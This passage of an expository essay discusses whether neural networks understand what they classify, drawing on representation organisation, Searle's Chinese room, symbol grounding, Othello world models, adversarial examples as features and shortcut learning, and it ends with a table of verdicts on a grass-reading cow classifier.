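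Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's organisation *fractured*, because it stores one regularity in several separate pieces, and *entangled*, because things that should be independent affect each other. They argue that the bred network understands the skull's symmetry and that the trained one is an imposter. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) connects this to causal models: two representations can be equivalent on observed data but give different predictions about what happens after an intervention.

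An obvious objection is that the organisation doesn't matter if every point has the right colour. Kumar and colleagues reply that it affects what the network can learn next. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested this reply. Both had also worked on the skull study. One of their tasks used the V-shaped function

*y* = *k*|*x*|

with *k* = 1. In a network built by hand, a single weight can set the slope *k* on both sides. They trained networks on a slightly different slope using only the right-hand side, then trained them back again, and repeated this many times. In the hand-built network, the left side can follow the right side out and back. In an ordinary network, the same units may affect both sides in unrelated ways, so training on the right damages the left. The well-organised networks forgot substantially less, both here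 and in a test with pictures.

The advantage depended on the new task suiting the network's organisation. Too large a change of slope could break even the hand-built network. There is also not always one correct organisation. Between −1 and 1, the V could equally be part of a repeating zigzag, and a network organised that way would adapt easily to different changes.

Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the trained network had some order that looking at single units would miss. They examined combinations of units and changed many weights at once, but still found disorder. They left open whether training on many skulls would produce better organisation. This matters for recognition because their networks were trained on one picture, while a collection of cow pictures contains thousands of examples.

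Kumar and colleagues have less evidence about large models. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in three out of three attempts but got chickens, ducks and geese wrong every time. GPT-4 didn't make this mistake. They point out that better coverage of the training data could remove an error without fixing the model's internal organisation. That is possible, but it means that correct answers can't count against their hypothesis, and only examining the model's internals could.

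### Contact with the world

Some philosophers doubt that any amount of internal organisation is enough for understanding. Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined a man who knows no Chinese in a room with a rulebook in English. People pass him questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules for matching symbols to produce answers that a native speaker could have written. The man still doesn't understand Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer can't gain understanding just by running a program, because it only follows rules for handling symbols, as the man does.

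Critics replied that the man is only part of a system, and that the whole system might understand. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and still understand nothing. Others proposed connecting the program to cameras and a robot body, but Searle said the cameras would only supply more symbols. This reply applies to every image network, even one that never mistook a cow for anything else, so his argument can't help distinguish a network that recognises cows from one that recognises grass.

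Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads to more unknown words. He proposed connecting basic words to the world through a learned ability to sort sensory input, and suggested neural networks for this. An image classifier is close to the component he had in mind, provided it connects each word to the right thing.

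Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made a similar argument about language models. They argued that a system trained only on the form of language can't learn its meaning, which depends on how speakers use words to communicate about something outside language. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people and learns to imitate one of them. When the other person asks how to fight off a bear with sticks, the octopus can't give a useful answer because it has never connected those words to bears or sticks. The text-only model that beat radiologists on X-ray questions shows that a system can score well without such a connection.

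One reply is that text preserves traces of the world it describes. Researchers trained a network only on lists of moves in the board game Othello and found that it had encoded the position of the pieces. When they altered that encoding, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, even if that position could not occur in a normal game. Richens and Everitt present this as evidence of something like a causal model. Kumar and colleagues cite a later analysis that found a collection of narrow rules in the network, including one that applies only when a player has just moved to A4 and two particular squares are occupied. The network may well represent the board accurately but work out that representation through a messy set of rules. Bender and Koller could also object that an Othello move, unlike a word such as "bear", has little meaning beyond its effect on the board.

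Mitchell and Krakauer (2023), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, described a survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in a meaningful sense. They suggested that people and large models may have different kinds of understanding, suited to different problems.

### Patterns that people cannot see

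All these accounts assume that people know which features belong to the object. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues questioned this in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). An *adversarial example* is an input altered to make a model answer wrongly, often by changes too small for people to notice. In a well-known case, such a change made a network label an image of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

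Ilyas and colleagues define a feature *f* as any calculation that turns an image *x* into a number. With labels *y* of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if

average of *y* × *f*(*x*) > 0

A useful feature is also *robust* if the average stays above zero when an opponent makes the worst permitted small change to every image. Suppose a feature adds up a faint pattern over 10,000 pixels and averages +50 for cows and −50 for camels. Changing each pixel by 0.01 can shift the total by 100, enough to turn a typical cow's score into a typical camel's, so the feature is useful but not robust.

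To test whether such features carry real information, the researchers chose a random wrong label for each training image. They altered the image imperceptibly until an ordinary network gave that label, then recorded the label as correct. A picture of a dog might now be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images classified ordinary, correctly labelled test images with good accuracy. The faint patterns added to the images must therefore have contained information about real cats.

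Ilyas and colleagues acknowledged that not every adversarial example works this way. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for examples that exploit blind spots in one particular network instead of features of the data.

The experiment also doesn't show whether the faint patterns occur in images of cats generally or only in this collection, because the test images came from the same collection as the originals.

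Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connects this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green before a certain date or blue after it. Every emerald examined before that date supports "all emeralds are grue" as well as "all emeralds are green". People naturally prefer "green", and Quine suggested that evolution gave them that preference because it helped their ancestors survive. A network has a different history, so it may generalize from different patterns, and some of these could be better guides to the world than ours.

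Other patterns may be artefacts, which come from the instrument or method rather than the thing studied. A lens flare, for example, can help predict where the sun is, but the camera produces it and it isn't an object in the scene. Buckner argues that researchers need a theory of artefacts in deep learning before they can decide which unfamiliar patterns to trust. Until then, they have only weak grounds for dismissing a pattern because people can't see it, or for accepting it because it works on held-out images.

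### Shortcuts in animals and people

People may also judge networks against an inflated idea of human ability. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses Buckner's term *anthropofabulation* for judging animals and machines this way.

Like the rats that navigated a painted maze by smell, students find shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe Alice, who immerses herself in the history of Hannibal, and Bob, who learns the chapter by heart. When the exam asks how many elephants Hannibal had, Bob gets the better grade. Educational researchers call his approach *surface learning*, and it tends to help with multiple-choice exams.

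People also rely on context, and recognise objects faster in places where they expect them. But Geirhos and colleagues note that missing context harms people's answers much less than those of networks. Using a shortcut on one task therefore doesn't show that a learner is incapable of understanding. Bob might understand Hannibal well if he studied differently, but his grade isn't evidence that he understands him now.

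### Verdicts on the cow classifier

On most accounts, the classifier that uses only the ground doesn't understand cows. It lacks robust competence, since its answer depends on the ground instead of the animal. It would also fail as a causal model, because it treats the ground as determining what the animal is.

A network that detects cows by the colour of the ground could still have excellent internal organisation. A single unit might measure that colour, use it consistently across the whole image, and interfere with nothing else. A network that recognised cows in any setting might be much messier inside. Good organisation can make knowledge easier to extend, but it doesn't guarantee that the knowledge is about cows.

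The ground is a robust feature in Ilyas and colleagues' sense, since tiny changes to the pixels can't turn a meadow into a desert. The grass is also really there, so it isn't an artefact. A feature can therefore be visible, real and resistant to small changes and still be the wrong one to use.

It is less obvious whether the classifier is mistaken about cows or correct about grass. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) holds that an internal state represents something only if it could also misrepresent it. *Use and usability* (2026) discusses a state that responds to both faces and electrical outlets. Taken alone, the state could correctly represent "a face or an outlet". It is wrong about outlets only if its task is to find people. Likewise, whether the classifier's response to an empty meadow is an error depends on whether its task is to find cows or pasture.

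The verdicts diverge more when the same failure could have different causes:

| Account | Reads only the ground | Encodes the animal but follows the ground | Reads only the animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust competence | No | Not in its answers, though it has relevant knowledge | Yes, for the changes tested |
| Causal model | No | No | Only in part |
| Well-organised internals | Depends on the network | Depends on the network | Depends on the network |
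| Harnad's grounding | "Cow" connects to grass | "Cow" connects to grass | "Cow" connects to the animal |
| Searle's argument | No | No | No |

The first two classifiers make the same mistakes, but only the one that encodes the animal has learned anything about cows. This difference matters to anyone asking whether a network can learn about cows from one collection.
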